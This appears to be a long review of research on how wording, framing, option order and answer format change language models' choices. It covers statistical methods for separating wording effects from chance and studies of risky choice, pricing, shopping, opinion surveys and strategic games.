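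*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what all versions should share: the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. Asking for "A or B only" in one version and for an explanation in another would break this rule. In tests by Wang and colleagues, several models were much more accurate when they had room to work through the problem, and a tester could mistake such a gain for an effect of phrasing.

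Some published tests define equivalence loosely. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes its rewrites as preserving the facts, but one rewrite changes "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate". A moderator would have good reason to decide differently depending on which description they saw, so a changed decision is poor evidence of inconsistency.

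### What a speaker's choice of frame conveys

Switching between gain and loss framing passes the strict check because a program can turn "85% on time" into "15% late" and back. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1986 that any theory of rational choice must satisfy description invariance, meaning that equivalent descriptions lead to the same decision. On that view, responding differently to the two phrases is a mistake.

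Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that logically equivalent frames can still convey different information. They call two frames information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* gives the example of a research team. Speakers are more likely to mention the success rate when the team is impressive than when it is poor, even if the record is the same, so a listener who hears about successes has some reason to think well of the team.

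Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tested whether such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect. Students rated a basketball player's value at 4.93 out of 10 if he "made 40% of his shots" and 3.42 if he "missed 60%". Other students read one of the two descriptions and estimated how often a typical player scores, averaging 42% after "made" and 49% after "missed". A third group received one of these estimates and was told both that the player made 40% of his shots and that he missed 60%. They still rated him higher when the estimate came from someone who had read "made" (5.50) than when it came from someone who had read "missed" (4.46).

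People who know the typical value should not need to infer it from the frame. In a second experiment, the gap between the two frames was 2.27 points for people who got every question wrong on a basketball quiz and 0.56 points for those who got every question right. Basketball knowledge made no difference to a framing effect involving medical treatment. This is good evidence that people infer what is normal from the frame, at least when they rate a single thing.

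Sher and McKenzie leave open whether the argument extends to choices between a sure outcome and a gamble. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* points out a separate problem with those choices. In the classic problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, the sure option mentions only the 200 who will be saved, while the gamble states both possible outcomes. Mentioning the other 400 in the sure option radically changes the framing effect.

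Inference from the speaker's choice of wording also doesn't seem to fully explain framing effects. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 people. Framing effects shrank consistently when the speaker was a competitor, whose hints deserve less trust. But they shrank only occasionally when the speaker had little freedom to choose the frame, even though such a frame conveys little information.

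A listener can also infer something false. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave people a report that girls do as well as boys at maths, or that boys do as well as girls. Both reports described equal results, but people who were better at inferring a speaker's beliefs were more likely to conclude that the group used as the standard had more natural skill. A framing effect can therefore be a normal part of communication and still lead to a bad decision.

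Language models learn from text by people who chose their wording for a reason, so they may have learned to draw inferences from that choice. They may also just associate "late" with bad suppliers. A tester can state the typical rate for the trade, or tell the model that a coin toss decided the wording. If the effect survives both, the model is unlikely to be drawing an inference from the writer's choice. Giving both the on-time and late percentages is a practical remedy, but testers learn less about the cause because the two prompts become nearly identical.

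### Separating wording from chance

Suppose a model chooses option A in 16 of 20 runs under one wording and 8 of 20 under another. The choice rates are *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.4, so the difference is 0.40. Its standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2/20 + 0.4 × 0.6/20) = √0.02 = 0.14.

The difference is 2.8 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.68. Wording very probably matters here, but the effect could be anywhere from small to very large.

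Many papers instead report how often the choice changes. If 0.8 and 0.4 are the true rates, one run from each wording will disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. A tester who ran each prompt once might report that rewording changes 56% of choices. But two runs of the first wording disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, and two runs of the second 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%, an average of 40%. Only the excess of 0.16 is due to wording, and it equals the squared difference in choice rates:

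[*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)] − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p* − *q*)².

With real data, even this excess is slightly too high, because chance alone makes observed rates differ. If the tester compares only distinct runs, the disagreement within wordings is 42.1% and the excess falls to 0.139. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) discusses the same bias and recommends at least 20 to 30 replies for most combinations of task and wording.

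*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' recommendations changed when a question gave the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. The questions covered medicine, money, careers and legal disputes, and two annotators checked whether the two versions of each scenario were equivalent. Recommendations differed in 34.3% of comparisons between the two versions and 7.1% of comparisons between repeated runs of the same prompt, so variation between runs explains only a small part of the effect.

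Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to remove chance. If the answer is a single token, the model then always gives its most likely answer, so a shift in choice rate from 51% to 49% reverses every reply, while a shift from 95% to 55% changes none of them. As with coherence, consistent replies to one prompt are not evidence that replies will stay consistent across prompts.

A test of framing also needs to measure how often ordinary paraphrases change decisions. Hwang and colleagues tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters and report that framing changed 28.6% of decisions on average. Paraphrases without any framing changed about 18%, which accounts for most of that figure. For Llama 3.1 8B, vivid descriptions changed fewer decisions than paraphrases did (17.4% against 18.5%). Descriptions that stressed particular values had an effect beyond that of rewording, changing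 39.9% of the model's decisions, against 18.0% for paraphrases. They moved the choice rate by at least 15 points in 30.5% of decisions, against 3.9% for paraphrases.

Spreading the runs over several paraphrases of each frame gives a more precise estimate of the framing effect. Suppose choice rates near 50% vary between paraphrases with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the tester has 100 runs per frame. With one wording per frame, the standard error of the framing effect is √(2 × (0.01 + 0.25/100)) = 0.16. With five wordings and 20 runs of each, it is √(2 × (0.01/5 + 0.25/100)) = 0.09.

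Failing to find a difference doesn't establish invariance. If the counts had been 12 and 11 out of 20, the interval would run from −0.26 to 0.36, which is consistent with a large effect in either direction. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) handles this well by setting a threshold of ten percentage points and allowing three verdicts. Of the 18 combinations of model and information limit it compared, two stayed within the threshold, ten showed a framing effect and six were inconclusive.

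### Balancing the order of options

Models often favour an option because of its position, as GPT-4o did when it chose between $3,000 and a car. Suppose the tester listed A first in half of the 20 runs of each wording, with these results:

| | A listed first | A listed second | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
| Wording 2 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 20 |

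The balanced difference is 0.40. If the tester had listed A first in wording 1 and second in wording 2, the difference would have been 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With the opposite arrangement, it would have been 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. The same model could therefore seem extremely sensitive to wording or not sensitive at all.

Keeping the options in one order throughout is safer but still gives 0.2 or 0.6, depending on the order. It can also hide an effect completely, since a model that always picks the first option will seem unaffected by any rewording. Testers should therefore report the results for each order as well as the combined result. They should also balance the labels, as in Foster's matching game, because otherwise they can't distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position.

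### Formatting effects and rigid scoring

The best-known evidence of wording sensitivity comes from changes that don't affect a prompt's meaning. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only capitalisation, punctuation, spacing and the numbering of options. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

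Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the choice of format could change a ranking. When one of two Llama 2 models led by at least two points, changing the format put the other model ahead by at least two points 14% of the time. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of scores across several formats. The models they tested are long outdated, and later work has questioned how much of the effect came from the models.

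Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording came from how replies were scored. Some tests take the option the model rates most probable as its answer, and others search the reply for an exact phrase. Both methods can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. They gave seven models twelve versions of the prompts for six tests and compared these methods with scoring by a second language model, which judged whether each reply matched the correct answer.

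Under rigid scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the prompt. When a second model judged the answers, the standard deviation across prompts was half a percentage point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with that standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 1.7.) Using the judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of four open models under different prompts from 0.30 to 0.92. A careful rule-based scorer for mathematics was as stable as the judge, so a second model isn't always necessary.

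This is a serious objection to the older results, because Sclar and colleagues' main scores also came from the probabilities of the answer options. It doesn't fully overturn them, since Hua and colleagues didn't retest the same models. Their results also show that a model's average score can stay stable while its answers to individual questions change with the prompt. When people marked the replies, all twelve prompts led to the same mark on 73% of questions. On the other 27%, some prompts led to a right answer and others to a wrong one. These changes largely cancel out in an average over many questions, but not in a test that asks about a single decision.

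The objection applies only partly to preferences, though a program can misread a choice. Suppose a model picks A 12 times out of 20 under both wordings, but under one of them it explains its choice whenever it picks B, and the program can't find an answer in half of those replies. The program then counts 12 As and 4 Bs, and the rate of A rises from 60% to 75% although the model's choices haven't changed. A judge can prevent this by reading each reply to see which option it selects, preferably without knowing which wording produced it.

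But the judge in Hua and colleagues' study also had a correct answer to compare replies with, and a preference test has none. If a model clearly picks North under one wording and South under another, better scoring won't make the two answers the same. Rigid scoring also can't plausibly explain the differences found in two other studies. Only 32 of the 20,111 replies in Zhang, Cui and colleagues' study were unreadable, yet framing changed about a third of recommendations in their main test. In the games studied by Ye and colleagues, every move was either "cooperate" or "defect", yet the format of a player's description changed the cooperation rate by 75 points for GPT-5.2 and 8 for DeepSeek V3.2.

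The permitted answers can affect how many changes a test finds. Zhang, Cui and colleagues allowed "yes", "no" and "uncertain", and 98% of the changes they found were into or out of "uncertain". A test that allowed only "yes" and "no" might have found far fewer. A test also needs a rule for refusals, because a model that always refuses would otherwise look perfectly stable. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) records the variation as undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid replies.

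### What to report

For each decision, a report should give the choice rate and number of valid runs under every wording, along with the mean and range of the rates. In the example above, the rates are 80% and 40%, and their mean is 60%. Reporting only the mean would hide the difference between the wordings, and the mean also depends on which wordings the tester included.

The range also grows with the number of wordings, even if wording has no effect. If ten wordings all had a true choice rate of 50% and the tester ran each one 20 times, the highest and lowest observed rates would differ by about 34 percentage points on average. With 100 runs each, the average difference would be about 15 points. A report should therefore compare the observed range with the range expected by chance.

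More runs and wordings won't average out the effects of the model, temperature or scoring method, so testers should report results for each setting separately. Sensitivity also depends on what they measure. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, found that prompts explained 36% of the variation in the originality of models' ideas, but only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas.

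The amount of checking should match the claim. In an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye and colleagues ask for modest checks when a simulation only suggests a hypothesis, stronger ones when it is meant to explain a cause, and the strongest when it will inform policy. At every level, researchers should publish the exact prompts in full, including system instructions and both option orders. Readers can then judge whether two wordings pose the same decision, which can't be determined statistically.

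## How wording changes individual choices

The EconEvals patience test provides the strongest evidence that a model's preferences can stay stable when the prompt changes. In this test, the model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. Fish and colleagues added a sentence giving the user's name and ran the test with 36 names on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance in the implied interest rate, and the name explained 0.31%, which is no more than chance would produce (p = 0.73). If the standard deviation between models were 3 percentage points, the standard deviation between names would be about 0.17 points.

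This analysis tests whether names move all the models in the same direction. A name's effect on only one model would be part of the remaining 1.8% of the variance. Fish and colleagues therefore also compared names associated with women and men, and with white and Black Americans. The only significant difference was by gender, in Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

A name is also a small change to the prompt. It leaves the question, options, order and language the same, and provides hardly any reason for a different choice. The result is good evidence that such a detail doesn't affect newer models' choices, but it doesn't show how those models respond to larger changes.

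### The price of an hour's wait

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, tested larger prompt changes on six models from 2024 and early 2025. The model acts as an assistant to a user who has just arrived for an appointment and can earn a refund by waiting another hour. It accepts or rejects offers from €0.10 to €1,000, in 100 steps, with five runs per offer at temperature 1. The price of the wait is the sum at which a curve fitted to the answers gives a 50% chance of acceptance. The table shows the prices in euros for the original prompt and five of its ten variants.

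| Model | Original | First person | Step-by-step reasoning | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 1.19 | under 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 6.14 | 1.72 | over 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.82 | 4.41 | 1.51 | 3.95 | 2.59 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 2.49 | 3.23 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.93 | 0.55 | 90.32 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
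| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 6.74 | 10.50 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 5.94 |

Cedro and colleagues report that changing the language moved the price by up to two orders of magnitude. That figure depends on three cases in which a model rejected almost every offer up to €1,000. These refusals differ from high prices because the model might refuse any amount. The largest rise between two measured prices was elevenfold, for Mixtral in French. Across the 15 combinations of model and language with a measured price, the median change was a doubling, which is still large for a translation.

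Claude's price nearly tripled in Dutch and almost halved in Chinese. A model might infer where the user lives from the language of the prompt, but Cedro and colleagues point out that the pattern doesn't follow the cost of living.

The first-person version also changes the assistant's role, because the user asks for help with one decision instead of relying on the assistant to make every decision, as in the original. GPT-4o's price fell by half. That drop of nearly eight standard errors was too large to be noise, but part of it may be a response to the different role. The user's gender is less of a reason for the answer to change, yet stating that the user was a woman or a man lowered Claude's price from €11.09 to €8.87 or €8.57, respectively. For most of the models, whether the prompt mentioned gender mattered more than which gender it mentioned.

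Some answers were odd under any wording. Most of the models tended to turn down free money when the wait was zero minutes, and one model's stated reason was that such an offer was suspicious. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made these refusals less common. Cedro and colleagues also found an offer that Gemini accepted or rejected depending on a single space in the prompt, even at temperature zero, though the model may have been close to indifferent between the two choices.

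### Chances of success and chances of failure

The framing study by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, published in October 2026, used newer models and checked its effect against repeated runs, as the previous section described. Each model gave a recommendation and rated the risk of the proposed action from 1 to 5. In a follow-up with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rating was 0.363 higher on average when the prompt gave the chance of failure, equivalent to about one rating in three rising by a point. The average shift was again 0.363 when the researchers rewrote the 32 scenarios in a conversational style, so the effect didn't depend on their template.

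In the main test, with seven models and 240 scenarios, the average shift was smaller, at 0.285. The shift was 0.535 when the chance of success was 20% and 0.109 when it was 80%. People who rated a sample of the replies without knowing the frame also found that the loss versions presented more risk.

The loss frame mostly made advice more cautious. Of the 2,153 recommendations that changed between the frames, 1,301 went from "uncertain" to "no" and 681 from "yes" to "uncertain". The advice switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 of 6,644 comparisons. A user who asks about the chance of failure is therefore more likely to be discouraged, but will rarely get the opposite advice.

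Telling the models to work out both probabilities and base their answer on them reduced the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced it to 6.7%, about the rate at which repeated runs of the same prompt disagree. Developers of advice services would do better to rewrite the user's question than to warn the model about framing.

### Facts about other people's choices

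A prompt can also influence a choice by describing what other people chose. In an August 2026 experiment reported in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, with equal probability, and a fixed sum of 10, 8 or 5 in one of the currencies. The lottery is always worth 10, so a fixed 10 is worth the same and a fixed 8 or 5 is worth less.

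In one version of the prompt, people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which is evidence that they like Tenits more. In another, they preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anybody would if the currencies were equal. The second preference doesn't show which currency people like, but both models still took the fixed sum more often when it was in the currency people had picked. With 100 sessions per model and condition, the standardised effect (Cohen's *d*) was 0.72, between the conventional thresholds for a medium (0.5) and a large (0.8) effect.

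The effect weakened as following the popular currency became more expensive. In the version with a real human preference, 37.5% of sessions followed the popular currency when doing so broke a tie and cost nothing, and 17.0% did when it halved the payoff.

The second statement was arguably relevant. The prompt introduced it with the claim that people tend to treat the currencies differently, so a reader could reasonably take "12 Tenits over 11 Tanas" as an example of people favouring Tenits. That conclusion appeared in all of GPT-4o's replies. The popular currency also came first in the description of the lottery, so position may explain part of the effect.

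In another experiment, the models read about a fictitious study of people betting on coin tosses, then chose whether to accept the same bets, which won $6 or lost between $2 and $7. When the people in the study had avoided losses, Qwen's choices implied that it gave losses 1.74 times the weight of gains. When they had taken more risks, the figure was about 0.94. For GPT-4o, the figures were about 1.24 and 1.07. It made almost no difference whether the study had 10,583 participants or 43, although a small sample is much weaker evidence of how people behave.

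Scientific papers had a similar influence. GPT-4o's weight on losses was 1.09 without a paper and 1.79 after it read the abstract of a review that reported strong loss aversion. Yechiam and Tarabeih interpret this as the model copying loss aversion even though the review describes it as a bias. But the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so the model may just have been following it.

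### Risky choices by reasoning and conversational models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!*, from February 2026, compares reasoning models with conversational models, which answer without extended reasoning. In an experiment that varied four factors, 20 models and 360 people chose between options such as an 80% chance of 5,000 and a guaranteed 3,500. The models answered each question ten times at temperature 1.

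| What varied | How | Reasoning models | Conversational models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Either gamble came first | Hardly changed | Changed a lot |
| Gains or losses | The same amounts were winnings or losses | Mostly consistent | Often inconsistent |
| Explanation | None, one sentence or a short mathematical one | More than half were very stable | Usually closest to the highest expected payoff with one sentence |
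| Odds | Stated probabilities, or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs | Changed moderately in leading models, a lot in most open ones | Moved far from the highest expected payoff |

When probabilities were stated, the choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a player who maximises expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. The difference between reasoning and conversational models persisted when the researchers changed the opening words of the prompt. Training seems to cause this difference, because a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models while the ordinary version did not.

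The study used only three pairs of gambles, and in one pair the two gambles have almost the same average payoff. A 33% chance of 100 is worth 33 on average, and a 34% chance of 96 is worth 32.64, so a model that picks the second gives up about 1% of the average payoff. Low agreement with the expected-payoff player can therefore make a model's losses seem larger than they would be.

The gain and loss test also compares different outcomes, winning 5,000 and losing 5,000, so it doesn't test wording. The measure counts a model as consistent if it reverses its choice when gains become losses. A player who maximises expected payoff does this, choosing the 80% chance of winning 5,000 (worth 4,000 on average) over a certain 3,500, and then the certain loss of 3,500 over the 80% chance of losing 5,000. A cautious player takes the certain option both times, which is a stable preference for safety but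 scores zero for consistency on this pair.

The test with lists of past payoffs is meant to resemble learning from experience, though the models only read the lists. A list also carries less information than a stated probability. If a gamble pays 10% of the time, about 12% of 20-result lists will show no payoff (0.9²⁰), and a model that avoids the gamble after reading such a list has made no mistake. The order test is the easiest of the four to interpret because nothing relevant changes, and reasoning models clearly do better on it.

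This steadiness doesn't carry over to every kind of choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the steady models here, yet in the main test by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, the gain or loss frame changed 32.6% of its recommendations and 33.4% of GPT-5's. A likely reason is that a model can calculate the expected payoff of a gamble over money however the prompt presents it. It can't calculate whether someone should try a treatment with a 40% chance of success unless the prompt says how much each outcome matters. Reasoning can therefore make choices more stable when there is a calculation to do, but it may help little otherwise.

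### Context that may properly matter

A September 2026 study of shopping choices supports the same conclusion. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked twelve models to choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products, such as a chef's knife. Before each question, a short context suggested either pleasure or practicality. The researchers used five pairs of contexts and balanced the order of the products. The test had about 140,000 trials, including versions with altered prices and descriptions. Each trial was run once, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

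The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium product in the pleasure contexts. The increase was largest (248%) when the user described the purchase as a treat after a small reward instead of an ordinary purchase, and smallest (36%) when the user paid with a gift card instead of from a bank account.

A good human assistant would react to some of these contexts too. A user who wants a treat probably cares more about quality, and one who wants a replacement "without overpaying" has practically said what to buy. The gift card gives the least reason to choose differently, because the user keeps any unspent balance. The models also responded least to the gift card, which suggests that much of the overall effect is a response to what the user seems to want. Sun and colleagues mention this possible explanation.

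Their other results fit this explanation less well. A model that infers a wish for quality should become less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed both changes, close to the 25% expected if the direction of each change were random. The models did respond sensibly to price and quality. Doubling the relative price of the premium product lowered its share of choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised that share by 44 points. The context seems mainly to have pushed models towards one product or the other without consistently changing how they weighed price against quality.

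Reasoning didn't reduce the effect of context in four Qwen 3 models, and it increased the effect in two of them. The effect grew with model size in one family and shrank in another. If the effect is simply an error, better models should show less of it, but if it comes partly from inferring what the user wants, they might show more. A tester could distinguish these explanations by telling the model how much extra the user would pay for better quality. If the gift card still changed the model's choice, inferring the user's wishes wouldn't explain the change.

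### Preferences in surveys

Format can matter more in opinion surveys of models. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A tester who concluded from one format that a model answers like people in Japan might therefore reach a different conclusion with another format.

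They also had the models compare pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. On a scale from −1 to 1, asking for reasons before the rating changed the average preference between long-term and short-term values by 0.77, but changed the average for attitudes to authority by only 0.015. Switching between four, five and six answer options had much less effect, with a standard deviation of at most 0.09 between the averages. The term "format effects" therefore covers very different changes, since asking for reasons lets the model analyse the letters before rating them, which is a bigger intervention than changing the scale.

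Khan and colleagues tested the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose that answer for every pair. When they removed the middle option, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. The ranking therefore appears with more than one prompt, but it may show only how GPT-4o breaks ties when it has to choose.

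Khan and colleagues write that models' preferences may be stable in narrow cases. They recommend that researchers who survey models register their methods in advance, so that they can't pick the format with the most striking result.

In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) tested how such influences combine. In five experiments with GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, they used every combination of option order, option labels, question framing and whether the model had to justify its answer. The models favoured certain positions and labels, and how strongly they did so depended on the framing and on whether they had to give reasons. Varying one feature at a time would have missed this. Telling the models that the order and labels were random didn't remove either bias, so the models were probably not treating the order as a recommendation.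 The tasks were judgments of similarity, so the study is better evidence about answer formats than about preferences.

Changing the labels can also replace one bias with another. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models of that time, whatever their size, had significant label and position biases on most survey questions. Small models favoured the label "A", perhaps because many English sentences begin with that word. When "I" was also available as a label, they favoured "I" instead. When the labels were letters that are about equally common in English, label bias became somewhat less frequent, but the models tended to show more position bias.

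### What defenders of stable preferences can reply

Many of these models are old, and position bias has declined. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds less of it in larger models on multiple-choice tests, and adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced it in almost every model. But those tests have right answers, so position should have little influence when a model can identify the correct one. Position may be the only basis for choosing when the prompt asks for a preference.

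Wording may change the strength of a preference more than its direction. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. The models ranked the investments consistently, almost never formed cycles, and avoided options that were worse on both measures. But moving an investment to another position could change the value a model attached to it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two could also change how strongly the model preferred one of those two. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the ranking is fairly stable and that the instability appears only when a model is nearly indifferent.

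The arithmetic of sampling shows why. At temperature 1, a model that must answer with one of two labels picks option A with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(*g* + *b*))),

where *g* is A's advantage in the model's scores and *b* is the effect of position. Suppose *b* is +1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second.

| A's advantage (*g*) | A chosen when listed first | A chosen when listed second |
|---|---|---|
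| 4 | 99% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% |

Changing the order of two options reverses a model's choice only when its preference is weak. A test that mostly uses pairs the model rates almost equally will therefore show much more instability than one that uses pairs with an obvious choice, even in the same model.

This is a good defence of rankings, at least when the options are far apart. It works less well for prices and interest rates, which, like the exchange rates between lives, depend on the point at which the model is indifferent. Wording can also change the model's choice across a wide range of offers. Mixtral's price for an hour's wait was about €8 in English and €90 in French, so it would usually have accepted an offer of €30 in one language and rejected it in the other.

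## How wording changes play in games and pricing

Describing a game differently can change both what a player expects the others to do and how much it values each outcome. If the prompt describes the other player as a friend, a model may give more weight to that player's payoff and predict more cooperation in return. Both are good reasons to play differently, so a change in play isn't always a mistake, even when the payoffs stay the same.

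Most of the tests use the Prisoner's Dilemma or one of the games below. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cooperates by refusing to confess and defects by confessing. The first three games below offer a similar choice.

| Game | What the players face |
|---|---|
| Chicken, also called Snowdrift | Defecting is best against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst result for both |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too, but defecting is safer |
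| Prisoner's Delight | Cooperating is best for each player and for both together |
| Coordination | Both players want to pick the same option |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to pick the same option, but each prefers a different one |

### The same games among friends and rivals

Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, paired each of four games (the Prisoner's Dilemma and the first three in the table) with five social settings: a business meeting, a chat between friends, a talk between teammates, environmental negotiations and international relations. They ran each of the 20 combinations 300 times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now long outdated.

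GPT-3.5 mostly defected, and each of the five settings affected its choices more than any of the four games did. It often defected even in Prisoner's Delight, where a selfish player should cooperate. For GPT-4, the game mattered more than the setting. It generally cooperated in Prisoner's Delight and Stag Hunt and defected in the other two games. Llama 2 responded to both, though slightly more to the game. All three models cooperated more when the setting was a chat between friends.

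GPT-4's pattern of choices doesn't require much strategic reasoning. The largest payoff in every game was 10 points, which players earned by both cooperating in Prisoner's Delight and Stag Hunt, and by defecting against a cooperator in the other two. A player who always picked the action that could lead to 10 points would make the same choices as GPT-4.

### Stories, numbers and the order of options

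*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,535 stories about dangers from AI, written by GPT-5.1, each with the structure of a standard game. In one, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. The story describes in words how good or bad each outcome is. One model chooses for both sides, and the main score is how often its two choices produce the highest total payoff.

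Fifteen models did so in 61% of the stories on average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, both sides cooperated 47% of the time, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

The researchers then added numerical payoffs to the stories. Across 14 models playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, equilibrium outcomes became 7.7 percentage points more common and the best joint outcomes 10.6 points less common. These figures can differ because a Prisoner's Dilemma outcome with one cooperator and one defector counts as neither. Repeated runs of the stories changed the overall score by only about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes.

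Results varied widely around the averages. The GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models reached the best joint outcome 15 to 30 percentage points less often when they saw the numbers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast reached it more often.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player hardly needs numerical payoffs, because the story already ranks the outcomes. But a prompt with payoffs resembles a textbook exercise, where the expected answer is usually the equilibrium, so some models may have treated it as a different task. A tester could check this by stating the same goal in both versions, either to maximise one's own points or to maximise the total.

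The second manipulation removed the stories and left only the payoffs. In 490 Prisoner's Dilemma games without stories, models chose the equilibrium 91% of the time on average. With the stories, mutual defection could have occurred in at most 53% of games. The shift is large, but the decisions differ because a minister who starts an arms race endangers people outside the negotiation, while a player who defects for points harms only the other player's score.

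For the third manipulation, Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order of the options in 180 Coordination games with explicit payoffs. Before the shuffle, the models matched 85% of the time, compared with 50% for two players choosing at random. Shuffling lowered the models' rate by 10.5 percentage points, which is 30% of their lead over chance. The rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell by only 3 to 6 points.

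If both players in this game see the same list, picking the first option is a good way to match without communicating, and isn't necessarily a bias. It fails only when the lists differ, so the prompt should state whether both players see the same order.

Cobben and colleagues also added text that changed the game itself, for example by introducing a trusted mediator who advises both sides. The mediator raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points across six models. In Chicken, mutual defection rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with binding contracts, because models often refused to give way after learning that the other side would. Refusing is the best response to someone who will give way, but both sides had received the same assurance.

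### One vote, two descriptions

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models a life-or-death vote between options A and B, described in two ways. In the first description, anyone who picks A survives, and anyone who picks B dies if fewer than half pick B. In the second, if more than half pick A, those who picked B die, and if more than half pick B, everyone survives. The table compares the outcomes.

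| Result of the vote | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Most people pick A | A-voters survive, B-voters die | B-voters die, A-voters survive by implication |
| Most people pick B | A-voters survive, B-voters survive by implication | Everyone survives |
| Exact tie | A-voters survive, B-voters survive by implication | Not stated |

The two sets of rules lead to the same outcomes except in a tie, which is very unlikely in a large vote. However, only the first prompt begins with the statement that every living human must choose, and only the first includes the promise "you will survive" for anyone who picks A. The experiment therefore can't show which phrase caused the difference.

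The models picked B in 4.3% of replies to the first description and 68.8% of replies to the second. Each model answered each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.1, so most of those answers were probably nearly identical. Even if each model counts as only one observation, the standard error of the second figure is about 5 points, so the gap is far too large to be noise.

Mistral's models went from never picking B to always picking it. The Claude models also never picked B under the first description. Under the second, they picked it in all 200 valid replies, but another 80 replies gave no valid answer. DeepSeek's models changed least, going from picking B 25% of the time to 35%, but there were only three of them.

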